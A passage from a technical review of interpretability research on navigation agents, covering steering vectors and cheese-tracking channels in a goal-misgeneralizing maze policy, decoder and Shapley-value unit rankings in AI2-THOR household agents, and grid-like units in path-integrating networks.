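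The straight-line distance d₃ is the surprising factor, because only the number of steps should matter to an agent that just maximizes discounted reward, and cheese right behind a wall can be many steps away. Mini and colleagues concluded that visual closeness to the cheese makes the agent more likely to pursue it. The evidence for this is weak, since dropping d₃ lowers the regression's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. They also fitted the regression to 13 of the networks, including this one. The weight of d₃ was zero in three of them and positive in one, while the other two weights were negative in all 13. They were also more cautious about d₃ than about the number of steps.

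The regression has only two outcomes, cheese or no cheese, but in some mazes the agent reaches neither the cheese nor the corner. In one maze that the researchers used often, it settles well below the corner.

### Channels that track the cheese

The output of a convolutional layer is a stack of grids, called channels. Each channel keeps the rough layout of the maze image, so a high number in its upper left usually reflects something in the upper left of the maze. A layer about halfway through this network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations.

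Grietzer looked through these channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive values at the cheese and negative values elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero slightly weakened the agent's tendency to seek the cheese. The researchers found eleven channels whose activity followed the cheese by moving it and watching the grids.

The evidence so far was mostly a visible pattern, so the researchers tested it by resampling. They ran the network on a second maze, copied the activity of the eleven channels into a run on the first maze, and let the remaining layers finish as usual. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's location, copying their activity should barely change the network's output when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes.

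Across 200 mazes, copying from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the figure was 11%. A second test, on 30 mazes, averaged the change in action probabilities over all free squares and added eleven random channels as a control:

| Channels copied | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
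|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As predicted, the cheese's location made a difference only when copying the cheese-tracking channels. But copying these channels had a larger effect than copying random ones even when the cheese hadn't moved. Mini and colleagues found the results somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's location, and suggested that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the action.

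### Moving the target by hand

The researchers then gave the network a false cheese location by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and leaving the others unchanged. The normal value at the cheese is about 0.6. The agent often went to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well the farther the target lay from the route between the start and the top-right corner.

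To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated a normalized path probability:

P_path = (π(a₀|s₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · … · π(a_{t−1}|s_{t−1}))^(1/t)

This measure is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the t correct actions on the shortest path to the target. In 13 by 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels with a smaller value of +1.0 in each gave 0.695.

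On a ten-step path, a score of 0.695 means that the agent has a probability of 0.695¹⁰, or about 2.6%, of walking straight to the target without a pause or wrong turn. For a score of 0.647, the probability is about 1.3%. These scores are not success rates, because they don't include the chance of arriving after a detour.

Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have ways of tracking the cheese besides these eleven channels.

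### The cheese vector

Another way to steer the agent doesn't require anyone to know which channels matter. It uses the difference between the network's responses to two nearly identical pictures:

1. Place the mouse on the starting square, run the network on the maze with cheese and record all 32,768 activations at the halfway layer.
2. Remove the cheese from the picture and run the network again.
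3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first. The result is the cheese vector.
4. Put the cheese back and let the agent navigate. At every step, subtract the cheese vector from the activations at that layer, then let the remaining layers compute the action.

In symbols, with A for the activations, m for the maze, c for the cheese's position and x for the mouse's position:

v = A(m, c, x_start) − A(m, no cheese, x_start)

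A′(m, c, x) = A(m, c, x) + αv, with α = −1

On the starting square the result is trivial, because subtracting v gives exactly the activations for the maze without cheese. This may not hold on other squares. Suppose a layer has two activations, which on the starting square are (0.9, 0.2) with cheese and (0.1, 0.2) without it, so v is (0.8, 0). If the activations two corridors later are (1.0, 0.5), subtracting v gives (0.2, 0.5), which may differ from what the network would compute there without cheese.

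Across 100 mazes, the intervention reduced the median probability of taking the path to the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the agent's movements incoherent, so the effect does not come from disturbing the layer in general.

Adding the cheese vector did not make the agent seek cheese more, which counts against the idea that the vector represents a general desire for cheese. Grietzer proposed that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location. If so, adding it would do little, because the network already detects the cheese there. In several mazes, subtracting the vector made the agent behave just as it did with the cheese removed, but in at least one maze it did not.

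The limits on transfer also support this explanation. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another with different walls, but only if the cheese was within about two tiles of its position in the first maze. Mini and colleagues found this limit by inspecting examples and did not measure a success rate at each distance.

### The top-right vector

Turner, who supervised the project, built a similar vector for the corner. Grietzer had noticed that the agent was more attracted to the top right when the highest reachable square there was closer to the true corner. Turner therefore compared the original maze with a copy in which he had opened a path to that corner. He ran the network on both with the mouse at the start and the cheese unchanged, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. (The formula in the main text of the paper has the subtraction the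 other way round, but its appendix and Turner's post agree on this order.)

Adding this vector at every step made the agent more likely to choose the path to the corner at decision squares in the 100 test mazes. It also brought the agent to the corner in the maze where the agent normally settles below the corner. Subtracting the vector had almost no effect, and Turner could not explain why. In one maze, the agent still moved sensibly when the added vector was ten times its original size, but not when it was twenty times.

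The top-right vector also transferred unevenly between mazes. A vector from a large maze worked in a second maze, but in a third it seemed to push the agent up and then right without quite reaching the corner. A vector from a small maze drew the agent to the middle of a larger maze. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector combined their effects, at least in the examples shown.

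Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It worked in much the same way on networks whose agents ever went out of their way for cheese, although the results were ambiguous for n = 2 and less clean for n = 14.

### Later work on the maze task

These edits show that the location of the cheese affects the action, but not how the network turns that location into a direction. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), a student project on the same network, examined the last convolutional layer. It compared mazes that differed by one wall and found channels that seemed to represent directions. When the total activity of channel 121 was high, the agent almost always went up. Going up also led to the cheese in mazes like those in training, but when the cheese was elsewhere, it often led to the corner instead.

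The author then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The share of runs that reached the cheese rose from 40% to 52%. This supports the view that the channel pushes the agent upwards. However, these mazes favour any change that weakens upward movement, and the author did not report the same test with random channels. How the network finds its way through the walls remains unexplained.

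In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) later studied this family of networks with saliency maps and a tool that colours pixels by how similar their activations are. Edges, corners and the mouse were easy to recognize in early layers, but the layer containing channel 55 was hard to read. In one maze, the saliency map highlighted the top-right region more than the cheese, and they wondered whether the agent used the corner as a stop on the way to the cheese. But when they placed the mouse in the corner, it had less than a 10% chance of moving towards the cheese. Their evidence comes mostly from single mazes.

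Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, trained a new maze agent that is easier to analyse. It multiplies the outputs of two linear filters where an ordinary network would apply a nonlinear function, so researchers can use algebra to break its weights down into simpler filters. Linear decoders detected cheese at one chosen position with F1 scores (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of about 99% or more in the main blocks. But the scores were already this high at the first layer, where they show little more than that the cheese is visible in the picture.

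Tracing back from the decoder's weights revealed a pair of filters that together act as a cheese detector. In separate ablations on 20 mazes, keeping only the two strongest filters per output channel preserved performance. The agent therefore needs little of the network, but this result doesn't show whether it relies on the cheese detector.

Other researchers have studied the training itself. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the task using fixed-size mazes with simpler layouts and varied how often the cheese appeared outside its usual corner.

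A later post, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, extends the work of Mini and colleagues to an agent with several items to collect. It reports that strongly negative activations mark regions of interest and become much more positive as the agent collects the items. It also reports that the agent does not develop specialized channels for choosing among its targets.

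## Finding the units that hold a fact: household agents in AI2-THOR

A researcher could spot the cheese in the maze network's channels by eye because they keep the layout of the picture. The units of a recurrent memory have no such layout, so looking at them doesn't reveal what they hold. *What Do Navigation Agents Learn About Their Environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) automates the search with iSEE, the Interpretability System for Embodied Agents. iSEE trains decoders to predict facts about the agent and its surroundings, ranks the memory units by how much they contribute to each prediction, and removes the highest-ranked units to see how the agent performs without them.

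The agents move through furnished rooms in AI2-THOR, a household simulator. One kind looks for a specified object, which it has to recognize in the camera image. The other goes to a specified point, and a sensor gives it the distance and direction to that point at each step. Both kinds have a GRU memory layer with 512 units, four times as many as in the Doom agent.

### From a human path to a decoder

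The analysis starts with paths that people drove through the rooms:

1. The researchers feed the images from a human-driven path into the trained agent in order. The agent updates its memory state at every step as usual, but its own choice of action has no effect, because the path is already fixed.
2. At each step they record the 512 units together with facts that the simulator knows exactly, such as whether the target is in view.
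3. For each fact they train a decoder to predict it from the units.
4. They use Shapley values, explained below, to rank the units by their contribution to the decoder's predictions.
5. They let the agent navigate by itself with the top units fixed at their average values, and compare its scores with those of the intact agent.

The decoders are gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree makes a prediction through a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether unit 37 is above 0.2. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fits each one to the remaining errors, and adds up their outputs. Unlike linear decoders, these decoders can use a unit that is informative only when another unit is high. This flexibility goes against the advice of Barez and colleagues to keep decoders simple.

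Dwivedi and colleagues released the recorded activations, their labels, and the code for the decoders and the ranking, so other researchers can try a different decoder or ranking method on the same recordings.

### What the decoders recovered

The facts included whether the target was visible, which nearby locations the agent could reach, which places it had already visited and how far it was from the start. Dwivedi and colleagues reported that the trained agents encode reachable locations, the visibility of the target and progress from the starting point. They do not highlight any finding about visited places in their abstract.

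They also decoded the same facts from untrained networks, which could reveal each of the four to some extent:

| Fact | How an untrained network could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Target visibility | The current image contains the target |
| Reachable locations | The current image shows open floor and furniture |
| Visited places | Traces of earlier images remain in the memory state |
| Distance from the start | Distance tends to grow with time, and a random recurrent network can serve as a rough clock |

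Target visibility and reachable locations are therefore weak tests of memory, even where the trained agent clearly beats the untrained one, because training may only have improved how the network processes the current image. The other two facts depend on the past, although the point-seeking agent's sensor makes distance from the start easier to work out than it seems.

Raw accuracy can also be misleading for yes-or-no facts. If the target is in view in 5% of steps, a decoder that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time. Researchers need a score that accounts for how rarely the fact is true before they compare trained and untrained networks.

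Collisions were hard to decode from these agents. By contrast, Wijmans and colleagues found collision-detecting units in their blind agents, which can find a wall only by hitting it.

### Ranking units by Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are memory units and the payout is the decoder's prediction. For a unit i among n units,

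φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of units that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of units in the set. v(S) is the decoder's prediction when it is given only the units in S, minus its prediction when it is given none. The second bracket is the amount that unit i adds to the prediction when the decoder is already given the units in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the units in which exactly those in S come before i, so φ_i is the average amount that unit i adds over all orderings.

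Suppose a decoder uses two units. Its prediction is 0 with neither unit, 0.4 with unit 1, 0.2 with unit 2 and 0.8 with both. There are only two orderings:

| Order in which the decoder learns the units | Added by unit 1 | Added by unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, then unit 2 | 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| Unit 2, then unit 1 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The values 0.5 and 0.3 add up to the full prediction of 0.8. Together, the units produce 0.2 more than the sum of their separate outputs, and the Shapley value splits this extra 0.2 equally between them. With 512 units there are 2⁵¹² sets, far too many to enumerate, but efficient algorithms can compute Shapley values for decision trees. Each value describes one prediction, so a ranking for the whole dataset has to combine values from many steps, usually by averaging their absolute values.

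Ranking units by Shapley value can mislead when units duplicate each other. Suppose units A and B always hold the same value, and knowing either or both of them adds 0.8 to the prediction. Unit C independently adds 0.5. Whichever of A and B comes first in an ordering gets the whole 0.8 and the other gets nothing, so averaged over all orderings, each has a Shapley value of 0.4. Unit C ranks first with 0.5, although removing both A and B would lower the decoder's prediction more than removing C. *Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) describes how correlated features in general share credit, so that less significant features can rank above them.

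Removing one unit at a time would not solve the problem, because A and B can each stand in for the other. *Feature Importance* (2023) compares Shapley values with one-at-a-time removal and concludes that both can be quite misleading when features are correlated. Shapley values can also mislead for other reasons, and *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs functions for which exact Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. Its examples concern classifiers in general, and it does not show how often this happens with recorded memory states.

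A more basic limitation is that the Shapley values divide up the decoder's prediction, so a high value means that the decoder relies on a unit, but the agent may not. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) identified two mistakes in using decoders to rank units. Researchers often evaluated a ranking with the same decoder that had produced it, so a good decoder could make a poor ranking look good. They also measured the information that units encode rather than the information that the model uses.

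Ghorbani and Zou's Neuron Shapley, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes in a survey of interpretability methods, instead applies the Shapley formula to the network's own performance. Here v(S) is the network's performance when only the units in S are working. For a navigation agent, v(S) could be the success rate. The ranking would then measure how much each unit contributes to reaching the goal, but not what the unit represents. Every value of v(S) would also require a new batch of episodes. iSEE's ranking needs only one set of recordings, but it depends on the later ablation to show whether the units matter to the agent.

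### Fixing a unit at its average

To ablate a set of units K, Dwivedi and colleagues fixed each of them at its mean:

h_{t,i} = h̄_i for every unit i in K

Here h̄_i is the unit's average over many recorded steps.

The mean is often safer than zero, but it isn't always a normal value either. A unit that acts as a flag, always close to −1 or +1, may have a mean near 0, a value it almost never takes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several alternatives. Resample ablation replaces the unit's activity with its activity on an independently drawn input, so the flag would still be close to −1 or +1 but would not carry reliable information about the current episode. Optimal ablation searches for the constant that harms the network's performance least, so any remaining harm is harder to attribute to a badly chosen constant.

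### Removing target and reachability units

In the object-seeking agent, removing 10 units ranked for the target (about 2% of the memory) reduced SPL more than removing 50 random units (about 10%) did, so the size of the removal cannot explain the difference. This result shows that the agent's behaviour depends on something in those 10 units, which a successful decoder alone could not show.

It is less certain that the ten target units specifically carry information about the target. Many units may be close to idle, in which case removing 50 random ones would have little effect and make a weak comparison. The ten target units could also be important to the network in general, so that removing them would disrupt almost any behaviour.

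Language models provide a warning on this point. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ranked the parts of five models by their importance for six tasks, such as addition and answering science questions. They then removed the parts that kept recurring among the most important for a task. When they worked with large components of the network, this usually did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type. But removing the components ranked for a different task was almost as harmful. They measured the difference as a specificity gap:

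gap = (loss on task A after removing A's parts) − (average loss on A after removing the other tasks' parts)

The gap was only 0.7 percentage points with one ranking method and 5.4 with another, but for individual neurons it was 29.4 and 26.8 points. This gives some support to iSEE, which also ranks individual units, although a language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons and the household agents' memory has only 512 units. However, the neuron rankings were inconsistent. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the top-ranked set for any one example, and the two ranking methods agreed on few of them.

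A household agent has one task, so the matching check would compare facts rather than tasks. Experimenters could remove ten units ranked for each of several other facts and see whether SPL falls as much as it does when they remove the target units.

The result for reachable locations provides some evidence of this kind. Removing the units that the decoders relied on most to find this information in the object-seeking agent's memory raised the agent's success rate, even though a person would expect an agent to need to know where it can walk.

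One possible explanation is that the agent holds the same information in other units. Another is that it can get what it needs from the current image, without what these units stored about earlier ones. The units may also have made the agent avoid narrow spaces too often, so that removing them led it to explore more. Recording where the ablated agent goes and how often it bumps into things would help distinguish these explanations. Reporting SPL next to the success rate would also help, since an agent that explores more may find more targets but take longer routes to them.

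### Six shared units in the point-seeking agent

A ranking can lead to the wrong conclusion even when the ablation has a large effect. Removing the units ranked for distance from the start destroyed the point-seeking agent's performance, which could wrongly suggest that the agent tracks how far it has come and cannot navigate without this information.

Dwivedi and colleagues instead traced the collapse to six of the removed units, which also encoded the distance to the target. An agent navigating to a point needs that distance, if only to know when it has arrived. The damage therefore probably came from losing the distance rather than the fact for which the units had ranked highly.

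The geometry of the task makes this kind of overlap likely. Suppose the goal is 8 metres from the start in a straight line. After 3 metres the agent has 5 metres left, so subtracting the remaining distance from 8 gives the distance from the start. Real paths bend and route lengths vary between episodes, but the two distances still tend to move in opposite directions. A decoder trained to predict distance from the start can therefore do fairly well by using units that hold the distance to the target, even if no unit holds the distance from the start.

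Separating the two facts requires removing the shared and unshared units on their own. The table gives the results to expect if no other units hold a spare copy of the information:

| Units removed | If the agent uses only distance to the target | If the agent uses only distance from the start |
|---|---|---|
| The six shared units | Performance falls | Performance falls |
| Other units ranked for distance from the start | Little change | Performance falls |
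| Other units ranked for distance to the target | Performance falls | Little change |

Both hypotheses predict the collapse after removing the shared units, so that result alone is not enough to choose between them. Li and Subramani divided the components of each pair of tasks in the same way. Removing the components that two tasks shared caused the largest loss on every task except addition. Addition depended more on the unshared components. Removing them eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks.

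Experimenters can also break the correlation before fitting the decoder. They could record episodes in which the agent has to walk away from the goal to get round a wall, or choose starting points so that the same distance to the goal occurs with many different distances from the start. Units that hold only one of the two distances would then stop predicting the other.

Later experiments support the suspicion that an agent may not need the position information in its memory. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained their foraging agent to predict its own position as an additional objective. When they trained an agent without this objective, decoders recovered position much less well, but the observed movement patterns hardly changed.

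Removing a sensor instead of a set of memory units is another way around the overlap. *A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration* examined agents that receive both visual input and a vector pointing to the goal. Many of their units are place-like, meaning they are active mainly in one part of the environment. Removing the goal vector affected these units more than removing vision did, because more of them depended on the vector alone. Fewer units were supported by both inputs in agents that always had both during training than in agents whose inputs were sometimes missing. The effect of an ablation can therefore depend on whether the agent was sometimes without that input during training.

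Newer work, like iSEE, combines reading and intervening. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) applies both to a recurrent agent that sees only a 3 by 3 patch of a 10 by 10 maze. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) studies large models that follow instructions in words. It argues that higher success rates do not prove that a model's components work as intended, and tests this by changing the cues in the input and steering the model's internal activity.

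### Memory built on someone else's path

All of iSEE's decoders read memory states that the agent formed while following a person's path. This gives every network the same images, so a difference in decoding accuracy cannot come from one agent having visited more informative places. An untrained network would also be a poor control if it chose its own moves, because it might spend the whole episode against a wall.

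Replay leaves the agent's update function unchanged, so a successful decoder shows that the trained network can store a fact when it receives this sequence of images. Replay cannot show how often the agent would produce such a sequence itself, or whether its memory holds the same fact when it does. An agent might circle the same table four times, which a person who knows what a kitchen looks like rarely does, and its memory of visited places would matter most in those episodes.

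A related problem in training agents is covariate shift, where the situations in training differ from those in use. *GridToPix* (2021) describes it in agents that learn while an expert chooses every action. Such an agent experiences only states that lead sensibly to the goal, so it recovers poorly once it strays from them. In iSEE, the shift affects the decoder, which learns from human paths, and the unit ranking derived from it. The ablated agent then follows its own paths, where different units might have ranked highest.

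In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence of what happens to memory when something else chooses the actions. They trained a simulated drone with a 64-unit recurrent memory to cross a 20 by 20 metre area while avoiding ten moving aircraft. In some flights, another controller took over for 10 or 20 steps before the drone regained control. During the takeover, the drone's memory kept updating from the incoming observations, as an agent's memory does during replay. They paired each interrupted flight with an uninterrupted one that had the same starting conditions.

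The researchers fitted linear decoders on 250 flights and tested them on 250 others, scoring them on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. In uninterrupted flights, the decoders scored 0.80 to 0.86 on the drone's current position. Scores fell after an interruption, with the largest and most consistent drops for the drone's next action and for facts about the past. They fell less for current facts, probably because new observations quickly replaced them. If the same holds for household agents, replayed paths are more reliable for studying target visibility than for studying visited places.

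A lower score could mean that the drone's memory had lost the information or that the information was now stored in a different form. Conrad and colleagues partly addressed this ambiguity by fitting separate decoders to the interrupted flights, but they acknowledge that linear decoders may miss information that is still there.

They then transplanted the memory state from an interrupted flight, taken at the moment the drone regained control, into the uninterrupted twin, leaving the twin's position and current observation unchanged. The twin's later collision rate rose by 4.6%, though some of that increase may come from the mismatch between the transplanted state and the twin's own flight. Erasing the memory at the end of an interruption also increased collisions, so the memory built under the other controller evidently still contained something useful.

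In another test, they gave the interrupted and uninterrupted networks identical observations after the interruption, and the difference between the two networks' memory states kept shrinking. When each drone flew its own path, the difference shrank much less. A changed memory leads to a different action, the action leads to a different view, and the new view changes the memory again. Replay breaks this loop because the agent's actions don't affect what it sees. Replay may therefore make an agent's memory look more stable than it is when the agent is in control.

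The comparison with iSEE has limits. The interruptions lasted a few seconds at most in a flat simulated world, and some of the substitute controllers were designed to steer badly, whereas a person driving through a kitchen follows a sensible route. But an agent in a replay never regains control. A single interruption of 20 steps caused more failed missions than four of five steps each, which suggests that the effect builds up while the agent is not in control.

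Recording both kinds of path would let researchers measure the problem. They could fit a decoder on human paths and test it on paths the agent chose, then do the reverse, and check whether the same units rank highest both times. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) similarly combines two sources of training data for a robot that plays air hockey. A trained "teacher" network processes the observations from a student's games while maintaining its own memory, and labels each step with the action it would have taken. The final training set has 20,000 of these episodes and 20,000 that the teacher played itself. A decoder trained on a similar mixture of paths would have to work on the agent's detours as well as on a person's more direct routes.

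## Linking memory units to places: grid-like units in path-integrating agents

iSEE starts with a fact and searches the memory for units that hold it. Neuroscientists who record from rats often work in the other direction: they pick one cell and find out where the animal is when that cell is active. Researchers have borrowed this method for trained agents. It has produced some of the best-known pictures of what such agents store, and a long dispute about what the pictures mean.

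### Rate maps

A rate map shows how active a unit is in each part of the environment. Researchers divide the floor into small squares, called bins, and average the unit's activity over all the steps that the agent spent in each bin:

r_i(b) = (1/|T_b|) Σ h_{t,i}, summed over the steps t in T_b

T_b is the set of steps spent in bin b, and |T_b| is the number of those steps. They then colour each bin by its average. Here is an invented example with a room of six bins:

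| Bin | Unit's activity at each visit | Average |
|---|---|---|
| North-west | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.6 |
| North-middle | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 |
| North-east | 0.9, 0, 0.9 | 0.6 |
| South-west | 0, 0 | 0 |
| South-middle | 0, 0.9, 0 | 0.3 |
| South-east | 0, 0 | 0 |

The unit doesn't mark a place, even though these averages form a patch around the middle of the north wall on a floor plan. The evidence is in the same visits, which are examined more closely below.

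### Place cells, grid cells and path integration

Place cells, in a brain region called the hippocampus, each fire at one or several seemingly random locations. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at every corner of a lattice of equilateral triangles that covers the floor. In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) describe how grid cells form modules. Cells in one module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts, and a rodent has a handful of modules with different spacings.

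Most researchers think that grid cells support path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements:

x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t Δt

Here x is position, v is velocity and Δt is the duration of a time step. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) explains that foraging rodents can return home in a roughly straight line this way without outside cues.

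The repeating lattice makes it easy to update the position estimate as the animal moves. If one cell in a module is active and the animal steps north, the next active cell is always the one whose lattice lies one step further north, wherever the animal is. Place cells with one patch each allow the same simple rule, but every position needs its own cell. Cells with several irregular patches can represent more positions, but the brain would have to learn a separate update for each combination of active cells.

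### Computing a grid score

Researchers use a grid score to measure how hexagonal a rate map is. They slide a copy of the map over the original and compute the correlation between the overlapping bins at every offset. These correlations form an autocorrelogram, which for a grid cell has a central peak surrounded by six others.

The next step is to cut out a ring around the centre, rotate it and correlate it with the unrotated ring. With ρ for the correlation at each angle, the score is

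G = min(ρ₆₀, ρ₁₂₀) − max(ρ₃₀, ρ₉₀, ρ₁₅₀)

Rotating a hexagon by 60 or 120 degrees moves each peak onto another peak, while rotating it by 30, 90 or 150 degrees moves the peaks into the gaps. If the brightness around an idealized ring follows cos(nθ), the correlation after a rotation by φ is cos(nφ), which gives these scores:

| Pattern | ρ₆₀ | ρ₁₂₀ | ρ₃₀ | ρ₉₀ | ρ₁₅₀ | Grid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
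| Hexagonal (n = 6) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Square (n = 4) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Parallel bands (n = 2) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |

A unit can have a high grid score even if its activity map is not a lattice. Three patches of activity at the corners of an equilateral triangle are enough for a high score. The six displacements from one patch to another have equal lengths and point in directions 60 degrees apart, so the autocorrelogram has six peaks even though the map never repeats. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, found high scores for units of this kind, so they treat the number of units above a threshold as an upper limit on the number of grid cells.

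### A network that learned to track its position

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained a network on the simulated paths of a rat in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. The network received the rat's starting position and heading, and then only its speed and rate of turning at each step. A recurrent layer with a 128-unit memory state fed a second layer of 512 units, each a weighted sum of the memory units. The grid-like units were in this second layer, so each is a direction in the memory state rather than a single entry.

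The network was trained to output the activities of 256 artificial place cells and 12 artificial head-direction cells, which respond to the direction the animal faces, rather than coordinates. Each place cell had a Gaussian bump of activity around a random point. During training, dropout silenced a random half of the second layer's units at every step.

After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's position error averaged 16 centimetres, compared with 91 centimetres for an untrained network. Of the 512 units, 129 (25.2%) had a grid score above 0.37. Banino and colleagues set this threshold by cutting each rate map into its patches, scattering the patches at random, and taking the score that only 5% of the scattered maps exceeded. About 26 units would exceed it by chance. They also scored the units of 500 untrained networks, which gave a lower threshold, and they used the stricter one.

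The result was stable across 100 retrainings, and an average of 23% of the units were grid-like. The grid spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 centimetres, each about 1.5 times the one before, a ratio within the range for rodents. Another 10.2% of the units responded to heading, and 8.7% were most active along walls. When the researchers trained the network without dropout, no grid-like units appeared.

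Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, also found grid-like units in a network of 100 recurrent units trained to output plain x and y coordinates. Square arenas tended to produce rectangular lattices, while triangular and hexagonal arenas produced lattices closer to those of real grid cells. Grid-like units appeared only when the researchers added noise to the network and penalized high activity. These units all had similar spacings, so the network did not reproduce the several scales found in animals.

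### How the navigation agent used the code

Banino and colleagues then built their network into an agent that learned to use camera images to find an unmarked goal. The velocity signals were now noisy, and a vision module estimated position and heading on about 5% of the steps. A second recurrent network chose the actions. It received the grid-like layer's present activity (the current code) and the activity saved when the agent last reached the goal (the goal code). Each time the agent reached the goal, it earned 10 points and restarted from a random place, then had to find its way back.

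A one-dimensional example shows how comparing two such codes can give the direction and distance to the goal. Suppose two modules have spacings of 3 and 4 metres, and each registers only the remainder when the position is divided by its spacing. If the agent is at 7 metres, the remainders are 1 and 3, and for a goal at 10 metres they are 1 and 2. Subtracting the agent's remainders from the goal's gives 0 and −1, and in a module that repeats every 4 metres, −1 is the same as 3. The only whole number from 0 to 11 with remainders 0 and 3 is 3, so the goal is 3 metres ahead. The agent was not programmed to do this calculation, but its action-choosing network had the information it needed to learn something like it.

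The grid-code agent averaged 289 points per episode in an open arena, while an otherwise similar agent that received exact place-cell activities averaged 238. In a maze whose doors opened and closed at random, the grid-code agent scored 284, the place-cell agent 91, and a standard agent with neither code 49. Only the grid-code agent reliably used shortcuts as soon as they opened. These comparisons show that the code is useful for navigation, but they don't isolate the effect of the grid-like units, because the whole layer differs from a set of place cells in other ways too.

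Replacing the goal code gives more direct evidence. After the agent had reached the goal six times, the experimenters replaced the goal code with the code from a random place the agent had visited. The agent went straight to that place and circled there, although it contained no goal, so the goal code is enough to set the destination. This test does not show which units mattered, because the experimenters replaced them all at once, including those for heading and walls.

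In another test, Banino and colleagues trained an agent without the goal code from the start, and it did no better than the standard agent. This result shows what the code adds to learning and is not an ablation of a trained agent.

Only the silencing test separates the grid-like units from the rest. The experimenters set a quarter of the goal code to zero and ran 100 episodes for each choice of units:

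| Units silenced in the goal code | Average score |
|---|---|
| The 25% with the highest grid scores | 126.1 |
| A random 25% | 152.5 |
| 64 of the 256 units, all with several patches but no lattice | 151.7 |

Silencing the most grid-like units reduced the score by about 17% compared with silencing random ones. A decoder also recovered the distance to the goal less accurately from the action-choosing network. The units with irregular patches are a good control because their maps are about as complex as the grid-like units' maps.

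The effect is modest. Banino and colleagues suggest this is because they trained the agent with random parts of the goal code missing, so that silencing units would not make it fail completely. The comparison is also flawed because the two control sets excluded units strongly tuned to heading, while the researchers describe no such restriction for the grid-like set. In their original network, 14 of the 129 grid-like units were also tuned to heading, so some of the additional damage may come from losing information about direction.

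### The dispute over the training target

Banino and colleagues wrote that grid-like representations emerge "in a generic network trained to path integrate". Schaeffer and colleagues tested this claim by training more than 11,000 networks with different recurrent layers, training methods and targets. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres. Few had grid-like units, even though one unit scoring above 0.8 was enough for a network to count as having them.

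What mattered most was how the researchers encoded position in the target. Networks that had to output coordinates did not develop grid-like units, whether the coordinates were x and y or a distance and an angle. Neither did networks with Gaussian bumps as targets. Grid-like units appeared when each target cell had a bump surrounded by a ring of negative values, which researchers make by subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one:

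f(d) = α_E exp(−d²/2σ_E²) − α_I exp(−d²/2σ_I²)

Here d is the distance from the cell's centre, σ_E and σ_I are the widths of the two bumps, and α_E and α_I are their heights. Even these targets worked only for a narrow range of settings. They worked most reliably in a variant that rescales each bump to sum to 1.

The reason lies in the wavelengths that make up the target. A single bump consists mostly of very long waves. Subtracting a wider bump of equal volume cancels the longest waves, while the shortest are weak in both bumps, so waves of medium length dominate. If the wide bump has twice the width of the narrow one, the strength of a wave with k cycles per 2π metres is

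F(k) = exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − exp(−2σ_E²k²)

This is zero at k = 0 and highest at k ≈ 0.96/σ_E, a wavelength of about 6.5σ_E. A target bump with σ_E = 12 centimetres therefore favours waves of about 78 centimetres, and doubling the bump's width doubles the favoured wavelength. The grid spacing in the trained networks also grew with the bump width the researchers chose. Almost every network had only one grid spacing.

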